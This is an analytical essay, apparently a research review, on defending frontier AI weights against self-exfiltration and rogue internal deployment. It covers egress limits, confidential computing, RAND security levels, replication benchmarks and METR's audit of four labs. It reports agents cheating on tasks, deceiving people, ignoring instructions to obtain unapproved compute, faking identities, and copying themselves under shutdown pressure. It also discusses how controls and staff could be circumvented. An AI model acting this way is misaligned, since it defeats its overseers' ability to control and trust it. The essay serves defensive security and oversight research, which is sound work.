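Encryption strengthens the second barrier, the need to obtain the weights in readable form. If a lab keeps the key in a separate, closely guarded system, an agent that finds a forgotten encrypted backup of the weights cannot run it.

That does not help with weights in use, which are already decrypted. Confidential computing tries to protect those with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware whose contents even the machine's administrator should not be able to read. RAND sets out how it would have to work for weights:

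1. The hardware generates the encryption key inside the sealed environment, and the key never leaves it.
2. The environment runs only code that people have audited and signed in advance.
3. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the model's answer.

In 2024, the experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still saw gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depended on the main processor for part of their isolation, and the manufacturers' threat models left out physical attacks. Existing systems also could not stop a series of individually permitted operations from adding up to a leak.

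Confidential computing would help most against an agent that had taken over the machine around the chip, and much less against one that could get its own code signed. A lab that adopts it therefore needs to guard the signing process about as carefully as the weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit protects the third barrier, the need for a way to get the data out. Anthropic calls it a "more unique, experimental control", unlike many of its other measures, which follow established practice.

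At the limit of ten gigabytes a day in the earlier example, a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) weights file would take 100 days to send. Without a limit, a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send it in less than 15 minutes.

The limit only slows the transfer, but that gives staff more time to detect it. If staff review outgoing traffic once a week and have a one-in-five chance of noticing the leak each time, they can complete 14 reviews in 100 days, and the chance that they miss it every time is 0.8^14, or about 4%. Without a limit, the transfer would probably finish before the first review. The calculation assumes that the reviews are independent. If staff mistake the leak for an approved backup every time, the extra weeks will not help.

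Compressing a model reduces this margin, so RAND advises labs to set the limit as if the file were at most a tenth of its stored size.

RAND's limits are much tighter than ten gigabytes a day. For its fourth level, RAND suggests limiting all connections combined to about 5% of the weights' size per year, so a full transfer would take about 20 years. It also asks for hardware that enforces the limit, such as low-capacity cables. This matters especially for insiders, because an agent cannot replace a cable, even with administrator rights that might let it change a software setting.

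Experts disagree about whether a busy lab can work under such limits. Some of RAND's experts thought the limits would be extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others expected them to fail at security and seriously harm that work. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues requires each enclave to be in a single facility and anything above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres.

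In 2025, Anthropic described its first version as preliminary and expected that it would take time to reach limits low enough to make theft very difficult. Setting a limit had already helped the company by forcing it to find out where its data was going.

None of these controls affects the fourth barrier, a place to run the copy.

### RAND's five levels and whom they should stop

RAND based its scale on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might gain access to the weights. The list has nine categories and runs from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND estimated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, then matched a security level to each class.

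| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor logins, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Few copies, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
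| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, supervised access, eight independent layers |

RAND does not list the model itself as an attacker in any of its 38 vectors. Five vectors are specific to AI and include flaws in machine-learning software and attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers, but in these the model is either what someone steals or a way in for an outsider. The closest match to an attack by the model is access that the organisation has approved, which RAND lists under human intelligence, next to bribes and extortion. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a commentary, similarly describes the levels as protection against a "malicious human actor" and lists escape by a rogue AI separately.

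This omission is less serious than it sounds for the technical measures. A limit on outgoing data, for example, works the same way against a model as against a human intruder. SL4 also includes a test that resembles self-exfiltration, in which software placed beside the weights continually tries to copy itself and contact the internet, so that staff learn of any gap in the isolation.

The omission matters more for the measures that deal with insiders. At SL3 these include regular screening, training, and warnings about prosecution, all designed for people. The scale also assumes that attackers with only an employee's access rarely have a state's supply of zero-days. A model that can find zero-days by itself could have both, and a lab built to SL3 would then face something closer to an SL4 attacker who is already inside.

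Labs do not publish their security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (*Security*, 2025) guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts them broadly at SL3. RAND considered SL5 impossible when it wrote its report, but the task force behind the draft standard hopes to make it available by 2028 or 2029.

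### What the EU Code and the lab frameworks cover

The European Union's Code of Practice is the most explicit of the published frameworks. It classifies self-exfiltration by models as an insider threat, and the passage that Delaney and colleagues quote also covers sabotage by models. But the Code binds only its signatories, and the law behind it does not explicitly state whether it covers models used only internally. California and New York require developers to describe their plans for managing the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use, but set no minimum standard for those plans.

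Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which the company first applied to a model in May 2025, is more detailed about controls and covers a narrower range of insiders. It covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not "sophisticated" insiders or state attackers who specifically target the company. Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

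ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders was new. Until May 14, 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026). The standard lists people and groups as attackers, not models. If one applies its definition of a sophisticated insider to agents anyway, an agent that maintains the servers where a model runs meets the definition and falls outside the standard, while an agent that only edits the company's website would be a basic insider. ASL-3 therefore left out the agents for which the insider argument is strongest, although two-person approval and egress limits would still restrain them somewhat.

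Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version relies on regular risk reports and on roadmaps, which set goals for security and other areas. Anthropic describes the roadmap goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and says it will grade itself on them openly. The risk reports treat the model as a possible attacker that could misuse its access within an organisation. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* lists self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployments among eight routes to catastrophic sabotage that the company identified. Coverage is better as a result, but a risk report gives the company's assessment of a danger, and a reader cannot use it as a checklist, as they could with ASL-3.

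OpenAI and Google DeepMind also recognise the problem in the versions of their frameworks that Delaney and colleagues cite. OpenAI wants safeguards that withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external) and model misalignment risks", which covers both human insiders and models, but it states this as a general aim. Google DeepMind describes measures for important internal uses where a model might undermine human control, but it gives them as examples and remains free to choose others. Neither passage mentions self-exfiltration by name.

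Even the first version of the draft standard for SL5 contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, though Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote it, call models that try to exfiltrate themselves a "distinct form of insider threat". They plan to address the threat more directly in later versions. They are waiting because defences against states already overlap substantially with what a lab would need against its own models.

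### How much of this is ordinary security

That overlap supports the main reply to the insider argument, that most of these controls are ordinary security practice applied strictly. Banks require two people to approve large payments, and governments keep secrets on isolated networks. Anthropic says that many of its ASL-3 measures follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations, and the SL5 draft adds to a general catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) assumes that a typical frontier lab has egress limits, approval by several people, hardware security keys, divided networks, anomaly detection and a list of approved programs, and of these only the egress limits are at all unusual.

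The reply is right that a lab does not need a new science of security to restrain its agents. The lab also benefits when other industries make security tools cheaper and train people to use them. For example, if demand from banks and hospitals leads chipmakers to improve confidential computing, AI labs can buy the improved hardware.

Better security elsewhere will not necessarily lead a lab to adopt these controls. The lab itself must decide which of its agents may work with the weights, how much data may leave the building, and whether two copies of a model count as two approvers. The controls also have drawbacks. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would slow work down, and an agent with narrow permissions is less useful to the people who pay for it.

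A lab could test whether its existing insider controls are enough for an AI agent. RAND's SL3 includes tests in which outsiders attack the company with an employee's credentials. The same testers could repeat the attack with an agent's credentials and at an agent's speed. If they got no closer to the weights than they had with an employee's credentials, the lab would have good evidence that its insider controls were enough for that agent.

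## The view that outside security matters most once a copy has left

A copied model still needs chips to run on, and unless it takes over somebody else's machines, it also needs money and accounts to rent them. On this view, security outside the labs matters most at the fourth barrier, where it determines whether a copy can find a place to run.

### The hardware a copy needs

Large models need far more memory than ordinary computers have. Palisade Research, which Ladish directs, has tested whether agents can install a copy of a model on another machine. The largest model used in the tests, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), takes up about 119 gigabytes. It runs on two NVIDIA H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent.

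The two-terabyte model in the earlier example would need at least 25 of these chips just to hold its weights. At the same prices, they would cost between $45,000 and $72,000 a month. Such chips usually come in servers of eight, so the copy would need four connected servers. It could not run on a hijacked laptop, and an owner is fairly likely to notice the loss of four servers this expensive.

Compression weakens this barrier, as it weakens an egress limit. RAND tells labs to allow for the file shrinking to a tenth of its size. Three chips would hold a file that small, though the compressed model might well be less capable. Two smaller models that Palisade copied needed only one chip, at $1 to $2 an hour. Anyone can download those models, so only the fourth barrier applies to them.

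A large model might also try to leave a successor instead of a full copy. Air and colleagues mention distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, as a way to reduce the hardware needed. Hintze (2026) found in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that small language models can in principle reproduce and evolve, but that a large model can't yet reproduce by teaching its offspring, for technical and economic reasons. That doesn't rule out a smaller, weaker successor, which would be cheaper to run and probably less dangerous.

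### Buterin's argument that defenders improve too

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superhuman AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the leading AI in the scenario becomes vastly more powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he thought people in such a world would also have much better defences.

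In the part of his essay on cybersecurity, Buterin expects the "endgame" to favour defence. Many professionals believe instead that software will always have exploitable flaws, so the best anyone can do is patch quickly and deter attackers. Buterin argues that an attacker will find plenty of bugs if nobody else has a superhuman tool for finding them, but that developers with such tools can check their own code before release and leave little to find. According to Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, he restated this optimism in 2026, basing it mainly on formal verification.

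Buterin also cites a trend in bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, but this is weak evidence because he took it from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. The argument about who has the tools is better and doesn't depend on the trend.

He concludes that society should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less, which means making ordinary systems hard to attack instead of watching everyone for signs of danger. He sets three preconditions for defence to succeed:

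- Local authorities run physical security, and the hostile AI does not control them all.
- The AI cannot break through every country's or city's computer defences at once.
- The AI does not control public discussion so completely that nobody wants to work on defence.

Buterin calls his arguments speculative and says he is more optimistic than most security experts. Others lean the same way, but more cautiously. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* makes the theoretical point that even an ideal attacker could not break into a system that an ideal defender designed and ran. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will favour defence "eventually, probably", especially in systems that are easy to patch and verify, such as phones and web browsers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) treats the outcome as open and expects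 it to vary from tool to tool.

Buterin was writing about an AI that tries to take over the world, and his argument is weaker for a copy that only needs somewhere to run. He expects bugs to persist in software where security isn't critical, because companies will use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. This doesn't trouble him because he is asking whether an attacker can seize the systems that keep people alive. But a copied model could run on any machine with enough of the right chips, and the owner may not consider that machine critical.

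The developer still has the original model, and usually much more computing power than the copy could get, which helps defenders more here than in *AI 2027*. The developer can therefore search widely used software for the flaws that its model would be able to find, and report them.

### What the critics replied

When Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, several AI safety researchers replied in the comments. Abram Demski pointed out that in the scenario, AI systems would be building all these defences, and the best of those systems are allied with each other. If a defence would block a takeover, the systems could fail to build it or build it badly. A lab that asks its model to secure the outside world against a runaway copy has the same problem, because it relies on one copy to keep another out.

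Tom Davidson thought the lab's staff might catch this by asking the AI for the 50 most promising defences, getting a separate list from human experts, and treating a glaring omission from the AI's list as evidence against it. Kokotajlo doubted this would work. He expected the two lists to differ anyway, and some staff to conclude that the AI was hostile without being able to convince the rest.

For software, Davidson seems closer to the truth, at least with today's models. Other people can test a patch, and a proof checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. In the same discussion, about whether people could enforce a deal with a superintelligence, Thane Ruthenis argued that it could exploit bugs in the checker too. That worry is about systems far more capable than those labs have now.

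Demski's other objection was that Buterin's picture requires many competing AI systems. Even hundreds of companies might not provide them, because they would train their models with similar methods on similar data. Kokotajlo expected the companies to merge or fall behind. He feared that a six-month lead would be decisive, and said he would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier. At least one of them would also need trustworthy AI, and he expected that making it trustworthy would delay that company by more than three months.

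Davidson replied that a lag of six months seemed fine, since a takeover and the physical defences against it would both take years. Lukas Finnveden suggested that several untrustworthy AIs might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that one of them could do better by informing on the others in return for a deal with people.

Buterin had raised the problem of unequal growth himself in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, asking whether competing AIs would stay close to each other in capability. If one AI is twice as capable as another and both double in a year, the leader is still twice as capable. But if greater capability also brings faster growth, the leader might triple while its rival doubles, making it three times as capable. A sudden breakthrough could also end the contest.

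This objection matters less for a single copy of a current model, because several companies have models of similar ability and the copy has no lab to train its successor. It would matter much more if one developer were far ahead of the others and lost control of its best model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, argued that people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead should be able to show him an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis. He asked why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. Even if a defence is feasible, it may be built late or not at all.

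The same holds for securing the weakest computers. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts that large technology companies will have the money and motive to protect themselves. It recommends outside help for open-source projects, small businesses, and the old networks and control systems that water and power utilities use. But most of these would make poor hosts for a copy. A water utility's old control system, for example, has no AI chips. A copy might use such systems mainly to get money or passwords. Machines with powerful chips and careless owners need the most attention, and nobody seems to know how many there are.

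Kokotajlo agreed that defending computers is better than hunting for copies, but pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because body armour for everyone isn't practical. If some computers that could run a copy will always be badly defended, somebody also has to find the copies and shut them down.

### Tests of the abilities a copy would need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in 2025 to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running. The benchmark has 20 tests in four areas: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model on it, and keeping access to it. One task is to pass the identity checks of a financial service, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the tests over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than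 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

Each test covers one skill, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model had a 60% chance of getting away. To escape, it would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If a model got through each of four stages 60% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. AISI also stresses that the tests are simplified versions of the real tasks. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to install a copy and keep it running.

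A more generous way of scoring the same benchmark counts a test as passed if the model has better than even odds of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Air and colleagues cite a result in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 15 of the 20 tests by this measure. A model can pass with a success rate of only 7% per try. Failed tries have no consequences in a test, but outside, each one could alert a bank or a cloud company.

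By May 2026, models had become much better at installing a copy. Air and colleagues combined the stages that RepliBench tests separately. They told an agent on one machine to break into a second one and install a working model there. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered questions. The table gives some of their results, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Installed a working copy |
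|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (openly published) | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (openly published) | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's models also improved, from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. The 33% excludes the 46 of 82 runs that GPT-5.4 refused. Across all 82 runs, it installed a copy in about 15%. Most models had only 36 to 48 usable runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the rise from 6% to 81% is much too large to be chance.

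Claude Opus 4 already broke into the target every time, so the improvement in the Claude models came from installing the copy. The target was very easy to break into. It had one simple flaw and none of the filters and intrusion alarms that a company would normally have, and it stored a password where real websites rarely keep one. The researchers also told the agent where to find the target and made sure the target had suitable chips.

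We can therefore infer little from the scores about how an agent would do against a well-defended cloud company. But they do suggest that a host's owner should no longer count on an intruder failing at the installation. Agents can also break into working companies. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* recounts that AI agents hacked into third parties during tests in summer 2026, most prominently in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

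The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. Their results therefore cover none of the first three barriers. Claude is probably much larger than Qwen3.5-122B, in which case a copy of it would also need far more hardware.

All these tests measure ability, and most tell the model what to do. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring inclination. An agent has to keep a service running while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down, and the researchers watch whether the agent copies itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which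 more than half of the models attempted this under similar pressure. Such results are hard to interpret because starting extra copies of a service is a normal way to keep it available.

The big labs have given these abilities less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for its ASL-3 protections, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. If outside security does matter most once a copy has left, cloud companies have as much reason as the labs to follow these scores.

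### How quickly copies could multiply

A copy that can make further copies is harder to remove, because defenders have to find every copy. In one of Palisade's demonstrations, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction. The researchers had prepared all the machines. In the more controlled version, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third.

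The number of copies grows if each one produces, on average, more than one working successor before somebody shuts it down, and the copies die out if that average is below one. The average is the number of attempts a copy makes multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour and a 6% success rate, a copy would produce about 14 successors in 10 days. Owners would have to shut the copy down within about 17 hours to keep that number below one.

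But these figures are for a copy that always has another suitable target at hand. If finding each target took two days, the copy would make five attempts in 10 days and produce 0.3 successors on average, so the copies would die out even with slow detection. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with enough chips is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Only a small fraction of internet servers have suitable chips, though Air and colleagues expect that fraction to grow as more companies buy the hardware and capable models get smaller.

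Better general security leaves fewer machines that an attempt can succeed on, through faster patching, and gives each copy less time, through faster detection. This is the best argument for the view, because it doesn't require every owner to be careful. If owners patch half of the vulnerable machines and notice intruders in half the time, each copy produces roughly a quarter as many successors on average.

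### What cloud companies could check

A copy that has money can rent the chips it needs from a cloud company instead of breaking into other computers. Stopping it therefore depends largely on what cloud companies require of new customers and what they notice afterwards.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making some of these checks compulsory. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), American cloud companies would have to verify who their foreign customers are and report any transaction in which one might train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rules would also apply to foreign resellers of American cloud services. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* adds that the government could bar individuals or whole countries. The department believed that many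 providers already collected the required information, so the rules would mainly have set a minimum standard.

AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Even if it came into force, the rule would be poorly suited to self-exfiltration. Its reporting duty covers training, but a copied model is already trained and only needs to run. The identity checks would be more useful, but a copied model has no nationality, and the rule aims the checks at foreign customers.

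An identity check helps because a model has no identity of its own. It would have to use a real person's or invent one, and either may leave traces that a bank or a cloud company can investigate. But a check that only asks for documents online is probably a modest obstacle. RepliBench includes such checks, and the best models of 2025 did well at obtaining money and computing power, at least in simplified tasks. Asking large customers to appear in person would be harder to get around, but it would also slow down honest customers.

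Once the copy is running, its activity may look ordinary. Air and colleagues list signs a provider could watch for, such as large file transfers and unusual use of chips, but many paying customers also move large models and run them all day. A provider is more likely to react to a disputed payment or a complaint from someone the copy has attacked.

A warning from the developer would help cloud companies a great deal in finding a copy that has left. The developer can tell them roughly when the file was moving and how much memory the model needs, which narrows the search to customers who started renting that much hardware at about that time. A provider that finds the copy can switch it off, while the developer no longer can. The developer can give this warning only if it has noticed the loss, so even the fourth barrier depends partly on the developer's own records.

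Renting computers gives defenders one advantage over a break-in, because the copy has to keep paying. A copy of the two-terabyte model would have to obtain at least $45,000 every month without attracting attention, and each payment would give a bank or cloud company another chance to ask who the customer is.

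## The view that security alone cannot hold a much more capable model

The overlap argument, the insider argument and the case for outside security all depend on some set of defences holding. People who doubt this make two separate arguments. The first, the ceiling argument, is that every defence fails against a capable enough model. The second is that a model could do serious harm inside the lab without its weights leaving. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other. The first concerns future models and is mostly a matter of principle, while researchers have already begun to test the second on real models.

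### A ceiling on every defence

A capability ceiling is the level of ability above which a defence stops working. A password has a low ceiling, while an isolated network with several independent layers of protection has a much higher one. If every defence has a ceiling, a lab that keeps building stronger models will eventually build one that its defences cannot hold. Safety then depends on the model's aims, or on a decision not to build or run it. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls holding back in this way capability restraint, and treats it as a separate source of safety from better safety techniques and better evaluation of risk.

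In his 2024 interview on AXRP, Ladish wanted labs to build and test controls for untrustworthy models, but he thought the controls would probably fail against a very smart system working against its developers. He said leading researchers on such controls acknowledge this too.

How much stronger each model is than the last also matters. Labs currently find problems in one generation and try to fix them in the next. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a forum post, argues that many safeguards that hold against a slightly stronger model would fail if AI began to improve itself rapidly. The lab would then face a far stronger model without having learned from any models in between.

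These are arguments from principle. Nobody has measured how capable a model must be to defeat a lab's defences, and nobody can test those defences against models that don't exist yet. Some technical limits may hold however capable the model is. For example, a cable that can carry ten gigabytes a day carries no more for a cleverer model. But staff can replace the cable, approve an exception or carry a disk out of the building, so the limit holds only as long as they don't. A very capable model might therefore get further by manipulating staff than by attacking the hardware.

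### Persuading staff

Ladish made the same point when he contrasted hacking with persuasion, as described earlier. He thought physical isolation could hold a superhuman hacker, but he meant one about 50% better than the best human, not a million times better. He knew of no comparable defence against persuasion, so security may fail at a much lower level of skill there.

The persuasion doesn't have to be dramatic. At one extreme, Ladish put something like hypnosis by video, which he called a little ridiculous "but probably not impossible". At the other, an employee works with a model for months, becomes attached to it and wants to help. In between, a model might be so useful to someone that they feel obliged to return the favour, or it might offer a convincing reason to make a small exception.

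Staff who feel no attachment to a model could still depend on it to know what is happening. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told US senators that if AI takes over AI research, the people in charge will resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and will rely on explanations the AIs write. A board that sees only management's reports can approve something harmful even if it feels no attachment to management. This is a forecast, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at 50%.

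Ladish suggested a defence in which one person talks to the model and retells the conversation to a colleague, who retells it to another. He doubted that a model could persuade the last person in the chain without talking to them directly. Filan thought this sounded like an annoying way to get work done, and Ladish didn't dispute this.

There is some observational evidence that agents try to deceive people, but the attempts are crude. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which agents created fake human identities for social engineering (manipulating people to get past a security measure). In another case, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and made some of their edits under a name that imitated an administrator's. Both cases fall far short of persuading several trained employees to break a rule they understand.

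In 2024, Ladish thought that superhuman persuasion might arrive before superhuman hacking, though he would not say this was the likelier order. The published evidence now suggests the opposite order, since models have found zero-days and their known attempts at persuasion have been clumsy. But few people have tested for superhuman persuasion, which Filan called "the kind of eval you don't really want to run". According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which analyzes METR's 2026 assessment of four AI companies, that assessment excluded indirect ways of undermining human control. Persuasion seems to be one of them.

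### What security achieves below the ceiling

Even if a capable enough model could beat any defence, security still stops less capable models, and better security stops more of them. Suppose the difficulty of the attacks a lab's best model can carry out doubles every six months. A defence that is four times as hard to beat then holds for an extra year, because models need two more doublings to beat it. If faster AI progress cuts the doubling time to three months, the same improvement adds only six months.

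A lab can therefore gain time by strengthening its defences or by slowing its models' progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for doing both. He says that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that capabilities must grow more slowly so that prevention can keep up.

If a model tries to reach its weights and security stops it, the lab also learns something about the model's aims while there is still time to act. However, a model that can judge its own chances may not try until it expects to succeed, so a long period without an attempt is weaker evidence of good aims in a very capable model than in a less capable one.

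The ceiling may also rise as AI improves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against badly built ones. Demski's objection to Buterin, that the systems building the defences need trustworthy aims themselves, applies here too. The reply about gaining time has a similar condition. A lab that reaches the ceiling a year later will be in much the same position unless researchers have used that year to learn how to give models reliable aims.

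### Harm without the weights leaving

The argument from rogue internal deployment doesn't depend on the model being superhuman. A lab already owns or rents enormous computing power, and its inference servers hold the weights in usable form. An agent that could start unauthorised copies there wouldn't need to send the weights anywhere or find outside computers to run them.

Such a deployment bypasses the third and fourth barriers, and it may bypass the first two as well. According to Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, both Anthropic and OpenAI use two-person approval to protect the weights file, but agents that run through the lab's ordinary inference service never need to open that file. Even RAND's strictest limits on outgoing data would not slow them.

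The table compares how much some common controls would help in the two cases. Nobody has measured this, so the entries are judgements.

| Control | Against a copy leaving | Against a rogue internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit on the weights | Strong: slows the transfer | None: nothing has to leave |
| Encryption of stored weights | Strong: a stolen file is useless without the key | Little: the running service has already decrypted them |
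| Identity checks at cloud companies | Partial: renting chips becomes harder | None: the lab has already paid for the chips |
| Limits on which agents can start new jobs | Little: copying a file may not require a new job | Strong: fewer agents can start one unapproved |
| An owner on record for every running job | Partial: may reveal preparations | Strong: a job without an owner stands out |
| Switching off the inference service | None once the copy runs elsewhere | Strong, once staff know that something is wrong |

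A rogue deployment could, for example, sabotage safety research or weaken the controls that would later stop a copy from leaving. Some harms don't even require an unauthorised job. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, which METR reviewed, also covers sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions in major governments. A model could attempt either while doing work a customer had assigned to it.

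### METR's assessment of four companies

The best evidence on whether current agents could start a rogue deployment comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Between February 16 and March 16, METR assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how it used and supervised them.

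METR sorted what it found under three questions:

- Means: what harmful actions could the agents carry out?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed, given the company's safeguards?

It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

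"Motive" here means a drive to finish a task or appear to have finished it, which is narrower than a desire for freedom. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits for this purpose. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Wiblin attributes this behavior to training, which rewards a model for convincing the grader that it has succeeded. A model with limited computing power is also more likely to succeed if it finds more. In one case, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular AI model through an account that turned out to have no credit left, so it found a free model online and used that instead, contrary to its instructions.

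An agent that took extra computing power for this reason would presumably want only enough to finish its task. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The observed behaviour is therefore much stronger evidence of a motive for small, short-lived deployments than of a motive to escape.

The agents' limited abilities reduced the danger more than their motives did. When they could easily check their progress, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary's moves. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. He wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for avoiding detection, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

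Models showed similar weaknesses in business. Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible, but it made nothing in four runs. Another organisation put an AI in charge of a San Francisco shop, where the AI ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

These failures matter because a lasting rogue deployment needs a long series of steps without a serious mistake. Rein expected a misbehaving model to get caught within days, or weeks at most, since achieving anything significant takes many actions. If each step independently has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, a 50-step plan goes unnoticed about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 61%. A seemingly small improvement in reliability could therefore remove this protection quickly. Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex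 tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, and Anthropic could still count this as a safeguard in its 2025 pilot report.

METR acknowledges that companies could withdraw from the exercise unannounced and could remove unpublished information about themselves. It says that no removal mattered to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment. Companies have more reason to remove embarrassing details than favourable ones, so the reassuring findings deserve slightly more caution than the worrying ones.

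The findings are also nine months old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. OpenAI's July 2026 incident happened after the period METR assessed.

### How labs have acted on the concern

After that incident, in early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It held back the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety framework requires, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as a reason that developing and testing a more capable model internally is itself riskier, even if nobody outside the company will use it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which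 a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened and attacked its own research environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the statement.

These steps go beyond containment, since OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence that its models behave as intended. It was hard for outsiders to judge whether the new measures were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the company had not yet published a full technical account of the incident.

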